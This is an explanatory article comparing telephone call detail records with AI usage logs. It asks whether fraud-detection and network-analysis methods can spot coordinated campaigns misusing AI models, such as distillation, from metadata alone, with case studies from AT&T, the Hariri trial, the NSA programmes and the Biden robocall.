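# Call detail records as a model for estimating AI misuse: what usage metadata can reveal without the prompts

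## What do call detail records and AI usage logs contain?

A call detail record (CDR) is an entry that a telephone company's equipment creates for each call or text message. It includes the two numbers, the time, the duration and the mast that carried the call, but not what anyone said. Over the past two decades, researchers have used millions of these records to map friendships, follow the movements of whole populations and look for fraud.

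Companies that run large AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, keep similar logs. For every request to ChatGPT or Claude, they record the account that sent it, the time, the network address and the amount of text that went in and out. Some customers misuse the models to write scam messages or propaganda, or to covertly collect answers in bulk and train a rival model on them, a form of distillation that providers forbid. They often spread the work over many accounts. Reading everybody's prompts to find them is intrusive, and under some contracts the provider does not keep the prompts. This is why there is interest in usage metadata, meaning whatever a platform logs about a request other than the text of the prompt and the answer, and in whether methods built for phone records would work on it.

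### The telephone record

Telephone companies keep CDRs for billing. Besides the basic fields, a modern record may include the number billed, the type of event (call or text), the route through the network, whether the call connected, and any faults.

Researchers get a reduced version of these records. *Leveraging Mobile Phone Data for Migration Flows* (2021) lists the fields they use most as pseudonymised numbers for both parties, the time, the duration and the identifiers of the masts. The datasets in *Tracking Employment Shocks Using Mobile Phone Data* (2015), one of which covers about 1.95 million people and 453 million calls, have five columns: caller, caller's mast, receiver, receiver's mast and start time to the second. They include only the mast in use when the call began, so they don't show whether a caller moved during the call. According to *A survey of results on mobile phone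 datasets analysis* (Blondel, Decuyper and Krings, 2015), operators never pass on names or real phone numbers, and in some countries they must also keep locations confidential. Except for wiretaps, operators do not record the content of communications.

The best-known use of call detail records is to build a social network, in which each subscriber is a dot and a line joins any two who call each other. The raw network is noisy because calls involving call centres and wrong numbers also create lines. Blondel and colleagues describe a common fix, which is to keep a line only if calls went in both directions. In one dataset, some phone numbers had up to 30,000 contacts before this filter and at most about 150 after it, which is a believable figure for a person.

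Mobility researchers trace a phone's rough path from the sequence of masts it used. This works at the scale of countries because 97% of the world's population lives within reach of a mobile signal. The review *Poverty Mapping* (2026) lists a dataset with the paths of 50,000 customers over two weeks, and a Rwandan study that linked the phone records of 856 subscribers to their answers in a telephone survey.

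Telephone companies search the same records for fraud. If a SIM card places hundreds of calls a day to strangers, always from one mast, and never receives any, it probably does not belong to an ordinary subscriber. Police use the records to find the people who called a suspect's number.

### The AI usage log

For a chat account, OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists the user's name, contact details, date of birth, payment information and transaction history. It also lists data that the browser or app sends, such as the IP address, device identifiers, operating system, time zone, and the date and time of each request. Prompts and uploaded files are listed separately, under "User Content". An older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* makes the same distinction and also lists the phone number and internet service provider. Since July 2026, Anthropic's policy for consumer accounts has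 also provided for biometric identity checks, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* (2026).

Programs reach the models through an application programming interface (API), using a key, which is a long password that belongs to an account. One account can hold many keys. The logs of this traffic mostly record quantity. OpenAI shows its API customers how many requests they made and how many input and output tokens they used (tokens are the word fragments in which models count text), and it can break these totals down by key. The sample in OpenAI's *How to use the Usage API and Cost API* shows 470 requests in about six and a half hours, with 141,201 input tokens and 9,756 output tokens. That is roughly 300 tokens in and 21 out per request, so even these totals suggest a program that asks for very short answers. According to OpenAI's *Audit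 logs* documentation, records of actions on the account itself, such as creating a key, also include the user's email and IP address.

The two invented entries below show a phone call and an API request side by side.

| Field | Call detail record | AI usage log |
|---|---|---|
| Who started it | subscriber 7F3A | account 2291, key 04 |
| Who or what answered | subscriber C81D | model "large-2" |
| Start | 14 March 2026, 09:12:07 | 14 March 2026, 09:12:07.418 |
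| Length | 184 seconds | 11.6 seconds; 6,140 tokens in, 212 out |
| Place | masts 0417 and 2250 | IP address 203.0.113.24 |
| Device | handset number | client software and version |
| Who pays | billing number | card or company invoice |
| Type | voice | chat request |
| Outcome | connected | completed |

Start time, payer, type and outcome correspond well between call detail records and AI usage logs. Length corresponds less well, because two people decide how long a call lasts, whereas an AI answer takes about as long as the model needs to generate it. Token counts have no telephone equivalent. Location is less reliable in AI logs, because a phone mast has a fixed position, while an IP address may belong to a data centre or a privacy service on another continent.

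The decisive difference, shown in the second row, is that a call joins two people, while an AI request joins one account to a machine. CDRs therefore already form a social network, while AI requests form a few hubs, each connected to many accounts. Two accounts' use of the same popular model doesn't suggest that their owners know each other. The filter that cleans up phone networks doesn't help either, because a model answers almost everyone who writes to it. Linking two accounts requires evidence that they share a controller, such as a common payment card, device, address or pattern of request times. Whether the telephone methods work on AI logs depends largely on the quality of this evidence, known as account linkage.

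Unlike a telephone company, which never had the words spoken on a call, an AI provider has to process every prompt to answer it. Working from metadata alone is therefore a policy or a contract term, and in many cases the provider could go back and read the prompts.

### Who holds which fields

A provider that sells directly to the customer holds both halves of the log, the account details and the requests. Other routes split them.

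One such route is a large cloud company such as Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. Customers who use this route have their accounts with Microsoft and pay Microsoft. *Abuse monitoring* describes Microsoft's own system for classifying the prompts and answers on Azure and looking for suspicious patterns in customers' usage. If a campaign kept half its accounts at OpenAI and half at Azure, each company would have only a partial log of its activity.

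A relay, which resells access by passing its customers' requests through accounts it controls, hides more from the model provider. ClaudeStore, an unofficial shop for access to Claude, states in its *Privacy Policy* that it logs customers' email addresses, payments, IP addresses, request times, models and token counts. The reseller therefore holds nearly all the fields in a usage log. The model provider receives requests from the relay's own accounts and, normally, its own servers, with many people's traffic mixed together. Office switchboards create a milder version of this problem for telephone investigators, because the outside record may show only the firm's main number, while the extension appears in the firm's own log. An ordinary business that builds a chatbot on an API key also mixes its users' traffic, without intending to hide anyone.

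### The Chutes trace

Providers seldom publish request-level logs. The largest public one comes from Chutes, a platform that serves openly available models such as DeepSeek and Kimi, along with models that its users upload. Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) released its full log from 11 April 2025 to 12 April 2026 in *A Year in LLM Serving*: 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users to 9,174 models, more than half of them private. Each entry gives the type of request, the model, an anonymised user, the server instance that handled it, the start and completion times, the delay before the first token, and the numbers of input and output tokens. For the last two months, it also gives the number of input tokens already cached from earlier requests. The log contains no prompts, network addresses, payment details or device information. Khilar (2026), who ran timing experiments on the log in *Fingerprinting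 the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, notes that its times are exact to the microsecond but that it has no field for the API key, so the account is the smallest identifiable unit.

It is uncertain how closely the trace resembles the logs of OpenAI or Anthropic. Much of its traffic clearly comes from software, since about half of all repeat requests from one user to one model arrive within a tenth of a second of the previous one, faster than a person can type. In three separate hours that Khilar examined, the ten largest accounts sent 77–87% of the requests. A mobile phone usually represents one person, which is much of the reason phone data is useful to researchers, but an account in this trace often does not. Accounts on a consumer chat service would probably be more like phones in this respect.

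The trace also has no labels, so nobody can look up which accounts belong together. But Nixon and colleagues noticed that users of one popular model became active in dense clusters in the middle of a month. As one possible explanation, they suggest that related accounts may have been splitting their traffic to stay under the platform's limits.

Other public datasets are smaller or lack a needed field. ServeGen, a study of 3.54 billion requests over four months, covers 12 models. BurstGPT has 5.29 million requests and no user identifiers. WildChat has the full text of about a million conversations collected over 13 months. It doesn't give times for the users' messages, so it is nearly the reverse of the Chutes trace. *Mooncake* (2024), a paper on the serving system behind the Kimi chatbot, came with 23,608 requests sampled from a single hour.

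### Where metadata shades into content

In telephony the border between metadata and content is fairly clean. In an AI log several fields sit on top of it.

Token counts are the plainest case. In the Chutes trace, Nixon and colleagues found long inputs and short outputs on a model that people use mainly for coding, and much longer outputs on a reasoning model. They also rebuilt conversations from the counts alone. In a chat, each new request normally resends everything said so far, so a follow-up must be longer than the previous prompt and answer together. For each request B they looked at the same user's ten previous requests and picked, among those to the same model and endpoint that had no follow-up yet, the request A that fitted most tightly:

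$$\text{in}_A + \text{out}_A < \text{in}_B, \quad \text{with the smallest gap } \text{in}_B - (\text{in}_A + \text{out}_A)$$

Suppose one request has 1,200 input tokens and 300 output tokens, and the next has 1,540 input tokens. The second input is 40 tokens longer than the first request's input and output combined. That is about the length of a two-line reply, which suggests that the requests belong to the same conversation and that the user's next message was 40 tokens long. This method is a guess, and the trace has no conversation identifiers to check it against.

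The *Mooncake* trace contains no text, but it includes a code number for each block of 512 tokens in a prompt. If two requests have the same code for a block, their prompts are identical from the start through the end of that block. Two of the sample requests share their first 12 codes, so their first 6,144 tokens are identical. The log doesn't show what the shared text was. It may be a standard set of instructions that thousands of customers use, or one operator's private script used on several accounts.

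File names and model choice can also reveal a user's purpose. A file name may be as revealing as a sentence, and Anthropic counts the metadata inside uploaded files as part of the input. When a request goes to a private model trained for one job, an analyst can infer a fair amount about that job.

Safety-classifier scores are the hardest records to label as either content or metadata. A classifier is a small model that reads prompts and answers and rates them for harm. OpenAI's *Your data* page says that its abuse logs may hold prompts, responses and "metadata derived from that customer content". ConductAtlas' *Automated Content Classification of Business Data* (2026) tracks an OpenAI clause for business customers that treats classifier results as metadata, on the ground that they do not contain the data itself. Such scores remain under zero data retention, the contract term under which a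 provider does not store prompts and answers after serving them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a version in which automated systems examine related requests together and the company's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. The score still summarizes what a machine read in the prompt, even though no person has read it. If a provider reports that it caught a network "through metadata", that metadata may have included scores like these.

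### Campaigns and error rates

A coordinated campaign is a set of accounts that one actor or group runs for a common purpose while the accounts appear to be independent. For example, a firm might open forty accounts under forty names to copy a model's answers. A company that spreads its work over ten API keys in its own name is not running a campaign, though its traffic can look the same.

Suppose a detector of such accounts runs on a platform with a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to campaigns. It flags 900 of those 1,000, and 1% of the 999,000 innocent accounts, which is 9,990.

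| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of all accounts that belong to campaigns | 1,000 of 1,000,000, or 0.1% |
| Recall | share of campaign accounts that the detector flags | 900 of 1,000, or 90% |
| False-positive rate | share of innocent accounts that it flags | 9,990 of 999,000, or 1% |
| Precision | share of flagged accounts that belong to campaigns | 900 of 10,890, or about 8% |

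So a detector that finds nine campaign accounts in ten, and wrongly flags only one innocent account in a hundred, is still wrong about eleven of every twelve accounts it flags. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

and when *b* is tiny the innocent term swamps the other unless *f* is tinier still.

Many papers instead report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a detector ranks a random campaign account above a random unrelated one. A score of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and 0.95 means the campaign account ranks higher in 95% of such pairs. Because the AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, a detector with an excellent AUC can still flag mostly innocent people when campaign accounts are rare.

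The same arithmetic applies when the detector looks for groups of accounts instead of single accounts. Resellers and teams that share credentials can look like campaigns. Khilar considers a case in which these honest groups outnumber campaigns ten to one and the detector cannot tell them apart. One in 11 of the groups it flags is then a campaign, a precision of 0.09, however well it links accounts that belong together.

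## What have phone records revealed about fraud and hidden groups?

Telephone companies and governments have searched call detail records for wrongdoers since at least the 1990s. Seed expansion starts from an account or event that investigators already know about and follows its links to others. Blind search looks for suspicious groups among all subscribers, with no known member to start from. Most of the clear successes have come from seed expansion.

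### Returning fraudsters at AT&T

AT&T lost large sums to people who opened a phone account under a false name, ran up a bill and disappeared. Closing the account did little if the same person could open another under a new name. But someone who changes name and address usually goes on calling the same people. Cortes, Pregibon and Volinsky (2001) used this pattern in *Communities of Interest* to recognise returning fraudsters.

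For each phone number on AT&T's network, they kept a list of the nine numbers it called most and the nine that called it most. All other calls went into a slot labelled "other". Nine was enough for most residential long-distance accounts, and a longer list would have picked up more misdialled calls. The list and the contacts around it formed the number's "community of interest". A program updated it every day with the formula

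$$G_t = \theta\, G_{t-1} + (1-\theta)\, g_t$$

where *g* is the day's calls and *G* is the running record. With θ at 0.85, today's calls have a weight of 15%, yesterday's about 13% and those of a month ago about 0.1%. The list therefore follows roughly the last month of a person's calling.

The first use was to find fraud through guilt by association. A week after a new account opened, the program counted the numbers in its community that AT&T had already labelled as fraudulent, and ranked new accounts by that count. AT&T's security staff investigated 105 cases. They were more likely to confirm fraud when an account had more fraudulent numbers in its community, although the relationship was noisy. This test gives some idea of the method's precision, but not its recall, because nobody checked the accounts that the researchers had not passed on.

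The second use was to match new accounts with old ones. Cortes and colleagues considered a library of the 1,000 most recent fraudulent accounts. AT&T gained tens of thousands of new accounts a day, so comparing each of them with the whole library took tens of millions of comparisons. One simple measure of similarity is the Dice score, which is twice the number of shared contacts divided by the total length of the two lists:

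$$\text{Dice}(A,B) = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

If the old and new accounts each have nine contacts and share six, the score is 12/18, or 0.67. A good measure gives more weight to a shared private number than to a shared customer service line, because very few people call the same private number while thousands call the service line, which makes the private number more informative.

AT&T built this into a system called the Repetitive Debtors Database. *Fraud Detection in Telecommunications* (Becker, Volinsky and Wilks, 2009), a history of the company's work, reports that the system "drastically improved" the amount of fraud detected, but gives no error rates. It also describes owners of adult chat lines who posed as florists or sweet shops to set up toll-free numbers, and never paid the bill. When AT&T shut a number down, its regular callers moved to the owner's next one, so the company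 could find the new line by checking which number they called next. Those callers had not necessarily done anything wrong, but a system that scored them by association alone would have counted many of them as suspects.

AT&T could tolerate such errors because analysts checked the alerts and could call the customer to ask. As Becker and colleagues point out, the same calling pattern may be fraud for one customer and ordinary business for another, and shutting down a company's phones by mistake is expensive. Unpaid bills and customer complaints also gave AT&T a steady supply of confirmed cases it could use to tune its detectors.

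Fixed limits worked less well. One early AT&T system had about 30,000 thresholds for measures such as calls per hour to a given country. Fraudsters could find a threshold by noticing when the company cut them off, and then stay below it.

### SIM boxes and robocalls

A SIM box is a device that holds many SIM cards. International calls reach it over the internet, and it passes them on as local mobile calls to avoid the fee the local network charges for calls from abroad. Call detail records tend to show its cards constantly calling strangers from one mast.

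Detectors based on this pattern can appear better in tests than they would be on a real network. *Bypass Fraud Detection* (2017) used machine learning on the records of 2,126 fraudulent and 4,289 normal subscribers, so a third of the sample was fraudulent. Fraudulent subscribers are a far smaller share of a real network, so with the same false-positive rate, many more of the subscribers flagged as fraudulent would be normal.

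Fraudsters have also adapted, using software that can imitate human behaviour. For example, it can give each card a "family" of numbers to call, so the card no longer seems to call one stranger after another. It can also link a card to equipment elsewhere, so the record shows a false location. *SigN* (2025) counts only 15 published detection methods since 2011 and concludes that these tricks limit the ones that rely on call records. Its own method looks for unusual delays in the signals between phone and network. Other researchers look for the sound distortion that an internet connection adds to a call. Ordinary call detail records don't include these delays or the distortion.

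Blind search has found some suspicious groups. *CallMine* (2023), a tool for exploring large call networks, found a group of callers, nearly all of whom were calling the same non-working numbers. Investigators had not labelled any of them as fraudulent, but their behaviour closely resembled that of confirmed fraudsters, which suggests fraud but does not prove it. In a similar analysis, INESC TEC's *Finding anomalies in large scale graphs* reports that the investigators who labelled the data had completely missed the suspicious accounts its method found.

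Missing labels distort error rates in two ways. If a detector flags a fraudster whom nobody has labelled, the test counts a false positive. If the detector misses that fraudster, the test doesn't count the miss, so recall looks higher than it is.

US investigators often begin a robocall investigation with a reported call, in which a machine dialed the number and played a recorded message. In a procedure called traceback, they ask the phone company that delivered the call which company it came from, then ask that company the same question, until they reach the source. State attorneys general also use the number of tracebacks that lead to a company as evidence against it. The Arizona Attorney General's Office sent warnings to 37 small phone companies and later moved on to four much larger ones.

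### The Hariri case

On 14 February 2005 a bomb in Beirut killed the former Lebanese prime minister Rafik Hariri and 21 others. The United Nations Security Council later created the Special Tribunal for Lebanon to try the suspects. They were never arrested, so the tribunal tried them in their absence. Most of the prosecution's evidence came from phone records.

The investigators knew when and where the bomb had exploded, and where Hariri had been in the weeks before. They looked for phones that had been active near him and found several groups, which prosecutors named by colour. The Red phones, which prosecutors attributed to the assassination team, formed an almost closed network. A prosecution analyst testified that about 88% of their calls were to each other. The rest were service calls to the phone company and five misdials. Of the calls between Red phones, 80% lasted a minute or less.

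A closed circle of phones shows that some people were communicating in secret, but not who they were. To identify them, prosecutors relied largely on co-location. If a secret phone and a person's known phone keep using the same masts at the same times, one person is probably carrying both. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, this evidence was strong enough to tie Salim Ayyash to weeks of surveillance and to the events on the day of the attack. The prosecution never identified the other five Red users.

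According to the Leiden Guidelines' *Call Data Records*, the court used tables that listed the relevant calls in order. The judges did not admit the raw records, which ran to billions of entries, too many for anyone to read.

The trial judges convicted Ayyash in 2020. They said that without one phone, Red 741, nothing would have linked him to the attack, according to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Salim Jamil Ayyash, Hassan Habib Merhi, Hussein Hassan Oneissi*. They acquitted the other three defendants, whom prosecutors had accused of helping to spread a false claim of responsibility. Two of these men, Hussein Oneissi and Assad Sabra, had allegedly used mobiles, called each other and been in the area where the false claim was prepared. The judges held that this did not prove that they knew about the attack or agreed to it. Lawfare's *Special Tribunal for Lebanon Hands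 Down Historic Verdict on Hariri Assassination Charges* notes that the judges found some facts more likely than not, but not proved beyond reasonable doubt.

The appeal judges reached different conclusions from much the same records. In the Special Tribunal for Lebanon's *Appeal Judgment* (2022), they found that the trial judges had miscounted how often a phone called Green 071 had used masts in one area, and they concluded from the evidence as a whole that Hassan Merhi had been its user. They also reconsidered a group of "Purple" phones, including the fact that all of them had gone out of use after the attack. They convicted both Merhi and Oneissi. The prosecution had not appealed against Sabra's acquittal.

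The parties disputed even the locations. They disagreed about how to interpret an estimate that the mast coverage maps were 60–70% accurate, and about whether congestion on the day of the bombing had pushed calls onto more distant masts.

So the phone records were strong evidence that a covert group existed, but weaker evidence of what each member knew. Gathering and testing that evidence also took enormous effort. The Asser Institute's *Asser in the media* (2020) put the cost of the investigation at $970 million, and the trial record ran to more than 171,000 pages, according to UN News' *Justice served* (2023). All three convicted men were still at large when the tribunal closed at the end of 2023.

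### The US bulk-records programmes

After the September 2001 attacks, the US National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting nearly all the call records of some American phone companies, hoping to find terrorists inside the country whom nobody yet suspected. Its analysts started each search from a phone number that they had some reason to connect with terrorism, then looked at its contacts and its contacts' contacts.

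The technique resembles AT&T's guilt by association, which also interested the FBI. Princeton CITP's *AT&T Explains Guilt by Association* describes newspaper reports that the bureau had asked several companies for "communities of interest" analysis of Americans' calls. Verizon said it had no such technology.

The NSA's programme became public in 2013, and a review group appointed by President Obama concluded that it "was not essential to preventing attacks". In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposed the programme, cites both findings.

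The government's best example was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver convicted of sending money to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. The NSA had found an indirect link between Moalin's phone and a number in Somalia it already knew. In 2020 an appeals court held that the bulk collection had violated the surveillance statute but declined to suppress the evidence, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *USA v. Moalin*.

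Congress replaced the programme in 2015. The phone companies then kept the records, and the NSA could request those within two steps of a particular suspect. Even so, in 2018 the agency received more than 434 million records, some of them duplicates, from 11 targets, according to FCW, a magazine on government technology. That is about 39 million records per target. If a suspect has 100 contacts and each of them has 100 more, two steps take in about 10,000 phones and every call they made. One contact with a busy business line adds many more.

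The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviewed this second programme in 2020. The programme had cost over $100 million in three years, and the Board found repeated cases of faulty data and breaches of the rules. Only two of the programme's 15 intelligence reports gave the FBI information it didn't already have, and one of those led to a new investigation. *Statement of Chairman Adam Klein* notes that by the time the Board finished its review, the NSA had suspended the programme and dismantled the equipment that collected the records.

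Defenders of bulk collection argued against judging it by the number of plots it foiled. Two of the Board's five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, opposed its 2014 recommendation to end the first programme. Brand argued that the programme was valuable to have in reserve because, during a large plot, analysts could check years of calls across several companies within hours and rule out false leads. Officials often cited Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the September 2001 hijackers, who had called a house in Yemen from San Diego. The NSA was monitoring the house, and the officials argued that American call records would have shown where the calls came from.

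This argument has some merit, because major plots are so rare that several years without a success don't prove much about a tool meant for them. But the 2020 review also counted ordinary leads, which are a much easier test, and found only two new ones. And in the al-Mihdhar example, the NSA was already watching a phone line, so an investigator could have asked the phone companies for that line's calls without collecting everybody else's.

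### The cloned voice of President Biden

On the evening of 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, telling them to "save" their vote for November. The caller ID showed a number belonging to the family of a former state Democratic chair, who was not involved in the calls.

The calls could be traced despite the fake caller ID because phone companies keep their own records of which company handed them a call. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the FCC, the federal telephone regulator, describes how the calls were traced. The tracing group found that a company called Lingo Telecom had put many of the calls onto the network. Lingo named its customer, Life Corporation. Life named Voice Broadcasting, a related company that had used its equipment to place 9,581 calls. Voice Broadcasting's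 client was Steve Kramer, a political consultant. Kramer had told the man who made the recording that nobody could trace a call with a spoofed number.

Only sixteen days after the calls, the New Hampshire Attorney General's Office announced in *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024) that it had traced them to Life Corporation. But it could not yet confirm news reports that software from the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs had produced the message. Call records could not show whether the voice was cloned, because a call that plays a cloned voice creates the same entry as one that plays an ordinary recording.

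The proof came from other evidence. A New Orleans magician said publicly that he had made the recording for Kramer with ElevenLabs' software. Investigators obtained the emails containing the script and audio files, and a record of the $150 payment. Pindrop, a security company, analysed the audio and also identified ElevenLabs' software as the source. ElevenLabs' usage metadata might have shown that the magician's account generated a short clip the day before the calls, but not that the clip imitated the president, unless the log also recorded which voice the user had chosen.

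After Kramer was identified, the FCC fined him $6 million, which he said he would not pay, and Lingo agreed to pay $1 million. In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 criminal charges (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). He had admitted organising the calls, so the dispute was over whether they were illegal. In a civil case brought by the League of Women Voters, a federal court ruled against him by default and banned him from making similar calls.

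Cloned voices were an issue again before the November 2026 midterm elections. In October the FBI warned that scammers were cloning candidates' voices to steal money and voters' data, according to *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (Markovic, 2026). That month the FCC was also taking comments on a request from the Club for Growth, a conservative group, to let political organisations make unsolicited robocalls to mobile phones, including calls with AI voices. ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) quotes the group's argument that political speech deserves at least as much protection as a message about a parcel. Critics feared a wave of deceptive calls. An FCC spokesperson later said the agency had "zero plans" to act on the request, according to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026).

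If such calls became legal, traceback would still identify the companies and callers behind them. But an unsolicited political robocall would no longer be suspicious in itself, so investigators would have to depend more on what the voice said.

### Starting points and rare targets

The table compares the searches by where they started and how rare their targets were.

| Search | Starting point | How rare the target was | Result |
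|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T's returning fraudsters | accounts already closed for fraud | regular cases among tens of thousands of new accounts a day | more fraud caught, after human checks |
| *CallMine*'s suspicious callers | none | unknown, because the labels were incomplete | leads, not confirmed fraud |
| Hariri's killers | a bombing at a known time and place | a few small groups of phones in a whole country | covert networks found, few users identified |
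| NSA bulk records | numbers suspected of links to terrorism | a handful of plots in a country of over 300 million people | two new leads in three years of the second programme |
| New Hampshire robocall | calls that voters had reported | one organiser | organiser identified within weeks |

Investigators could find a rare target when they had specific facts to search with. The Red phones were a tiny fraction of Lebanon's phones, but investigators knew the time and place of the bombing and the victim's movements, and comparing phone records with these ruled out almost everyone else. In New Hampshire, investigators did not have to search through other subscribers, because each company only had to look up where particular calls had come from.

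The NSA also had starting points, but they were only suspicions, whereas AT&T began with accounts it had confirmed as fraudulent. Each new suspect AT&T found was a customer whom its staff could investigate at little cost. The NSA traced connections through thousands of people, nearly all of them innocent, to look for something very rare. The cases also differ in secrecy, cost and many other ways, so they can't show exactly how much each factor mattered.

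An AI company that has just banned an account for fraud is in a position like AT&T's if it can find links between accounts as reliable as a list of phone contacts. If it has no known account to start from, its situation is closer to the one in *CallMine*, and it should expect a list of leads that somebody still has to check.

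## Does social-network analysis carry over from phone calls to AI accounts?

Most social-network analysis does not carry over directly, because the standard measures describe contact between people, and two AI accounts normally have no contact. Fraud teams at social networks, webmail services and payment apps have faced a similar problem, and they group accounts by what the accounts share instead. An AI provider can do the same, although AI logs lack some of what made this work on Facebook.

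### What happens to the phone measures

The strength of a tie between two callers is usually the time they spend talking. Onnela, Saramäki and colleagues, in *Structure and tie strengths in mobile communication networks*, measured it for 4.6 million people over 18 weeks. They also measured how far the two people's circles overlapped:

$$O_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}}{(k_i - 1) + (k_j - 1) - n_{ij}}$$

Here *k* is the number of contacts each person has and *n* is the number they have in common. If one person has six contacts, the other has five and they share three, the overlap is 3/(5+4−3), or 0.5. For about 95% of the ties, overlap rose with talking time. People talked longest within their own circle, and weak ties, those with little talking time, connected the circles. When the researchers deleted ties starting with the weakest, the network broke into disconnected pieces once about 80% were gone,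 but it only shrank when they started with the strongest.

In an AI log, every tie connects an account to a model. A provider can measure a tie's strength in tokens, but this shows only how much the account uses the model. The overlap between the two ends' contacts is always zero, because the account's contacts are all models and the model's are all accounts.

Reciprocity fails too. Wang, Strathman and colleagues (2011), in *Weighted reciprocity in human communication networks*, defined the imbalance between two callers as

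$$R_{ij} = |\ln p_{ij} - \ln p_{ji}|$$

where *p* is the share of one person's calls that go to the other. Zero means perfect balance. In the records of 8 million subscribers, 49% of the links from a caller to another subscriber got no call in return. Among pairs who did call each other, 28% were roughly balanced, and in 14% one person was more than nine times as likely to call as the other. A model never starts a conversation with a customer, so one of the two shares is zero and *R* is infinite for every pair in the log.

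A community is a group with many links inside it and few to the outside. Blondel and colleagues describe a Belgian phone network in which an algorithm using only call data found communities that were nearly all French-speaking or all Flemish. They also warn that different algorithms find different communities, partly because phone networks contain many sparse branches. *Shared Nodes of Overlapping Communities in Complex Networks* (2025) reports that in another phone network, a single link typically joined one community to the next. The same algorithms would run on an AI log, but they would mostly group accounts by the models they use, producing market segments such as the users of the cheapest coding model.

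Investigators also look for brokers, who connect other people in a network. *Forensic Analysis of Phone Call Networks* (2013) presents a tool that finds them by betweenness centrality, which counts how many of the network's shortest paths pass through each person. Removing brokers may break up a criminal organisation, according to *Visualizing criminal networks reconstructed from mobile phone records* (2014). In an AI log, the biggest broker by this measure would usually be the most popular model. Even if a provider links accounts by shared payment cards and devices, a central account passes no messages between the others, so banning it doesn't cut them off. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes reseller networks with no single point of failure, in which a new account replaced each banned one.

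### Where AI users do have ties

Some AI services record contact between users. In a shared workspace, an administrator invites members, who may open the same projects and conversations. A referral scheme links the person who sent an invitation to the person who accepted it. Software agents that message one another leave records very similar to call detail records. Tie strength and brokerage are meaningful measures for these agents, since an agent that hands out work to twenty others connects them. Reciprocity is still a doubtful measure, because many agents reply to every message automatically.

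These ties mostly involve people who aren't hiding their connection. The operator of a coordinated campaign has good reason to keep its accounts out of a shared workspace. Referrals may be an exception. If the provider rewards them with free credit, an operator can profit by inviting its own accounts, and the invitations link those accounts.

### Building a graph from shared attributes

For everyone else, the provider has to construct the links. The usual method has four steps:

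1. List the accounts on one side and the attributes on the other, such as a particular card, device, network address, phone number or sign-up hour. Draw a line from each account to every attribute it has used.
2. Project this graph onto the accounts. That means removing the attributes and joining any two accounts that had one in common.
3. Give each join a weight, normally higher for a rarer attribute, and add up the weights if two accounts share several.
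4. Delete the weak joins and look for groups among the rest.

The projection links every pair of accounts that share an attribute, so an attribute shared by *k* accounts produces *k*(*k*−1)/2 pairs, many of which can be false. Suppose 1,000 unrelated accounts use the same exit address, the public address through which a company network or privacy service sends its traffic. They produce 499,500 false pairs. Two accounts that pay with the same card produce only one pair, which probably reflects a real connection, but without weights it can't be distinguished from the false ones.

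The table compares two of several ways to weight by rarity. The gentle one is ln(*N*/*k*), where *N* is the number of accounts on the platform, and the steep one is 1/(*k*−1).

| Shared attribute | Accounts | Pairs | Gentle weight per pair | Steep weight per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit address | 1,000 | 499,500 | 6.9 | 0.001 |
| Stolen card | 40 | 780 | 10.1 | 0.026 |
| Family tablet | 4 | 6 | 12.4 | 0.33 |
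| Card | 2 | 1 | 13.1 | 1 |

With the steep weight, a cut-off of 0.1 removes all 499,500 false pairs and keeps the shared card. But it also keeps the family and removes the forty accounts on a stolen card, the most suspicious group in the table.

With the gentle weight, a cut-off of 8 would keep the stolen card and remove the address. But two people who share two busy addresses would score 6.9 + 6.9 = 13.8, which is above the cut-off and higher than the score for two people who share a card. Adding the scores assumes that the addresses are independent evidence, but they often aren't, because colleagues on the same office network probably also use the same company privacy service.

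Weighting a shared attribute by its rarity works well for addresses, which strangers often share, but poorly for cards, because strangers almost never share a card and more accounts on one should raise suspicion. The weight therefore has to depend on the type of attribute as well as on how many accounts have it.

The simplest method for the last step is connected components, which puts two accounts in the same group if any chain of joins connects them. It is fast, but one mistaken join can merge two groups. The Louvain method is more selective. It starts with each account in its own group and moves accounts into a neighbour's group whenever this raises the weight of the joins inside groups, relative to what chance would produce. It then treats each group as a single account and repeats these steps.

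### Lockstep detection at Facebook

Another way to remove false pairs is to link accounts only when they act together. Facebook developed this approach to detect sellers of fake Likes, who control a limited number of accounts and have to reuse them for many customers.

*CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) looked for groups of at least *n* users who had all liked the same *m* Pages, with the Likes for each Page falling within a short window. Each Page has its own window, so waiting a few months between customers doesn't help a seller of Likes avoid detection.

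Checking every combination of users and Pages would take far too long, so the program starts from a random Like and collects the other users who liked that Page at about the same time. It then looks for more Pages that these users liked together, shifts the time windows to fit their Likes better, and repeats. A user can miss a few of the Pages and still count as part of the group.

Beutel and colleagues ran this method on up to 10.4 billion Likes. To check the results, they investigated 22 randomly chosen groups and found deceitful Likes in all 22. With a sample that small, the true precision could be as low as 87% at 95% confidence. They had no labelled Facebook data for calculating recall, so they planted attacks in an artificial dataset. One run found nearly all the accounts in large attacks, but it often missed attacks of 50 users and 25 Pages, the smallest size that met the definition.

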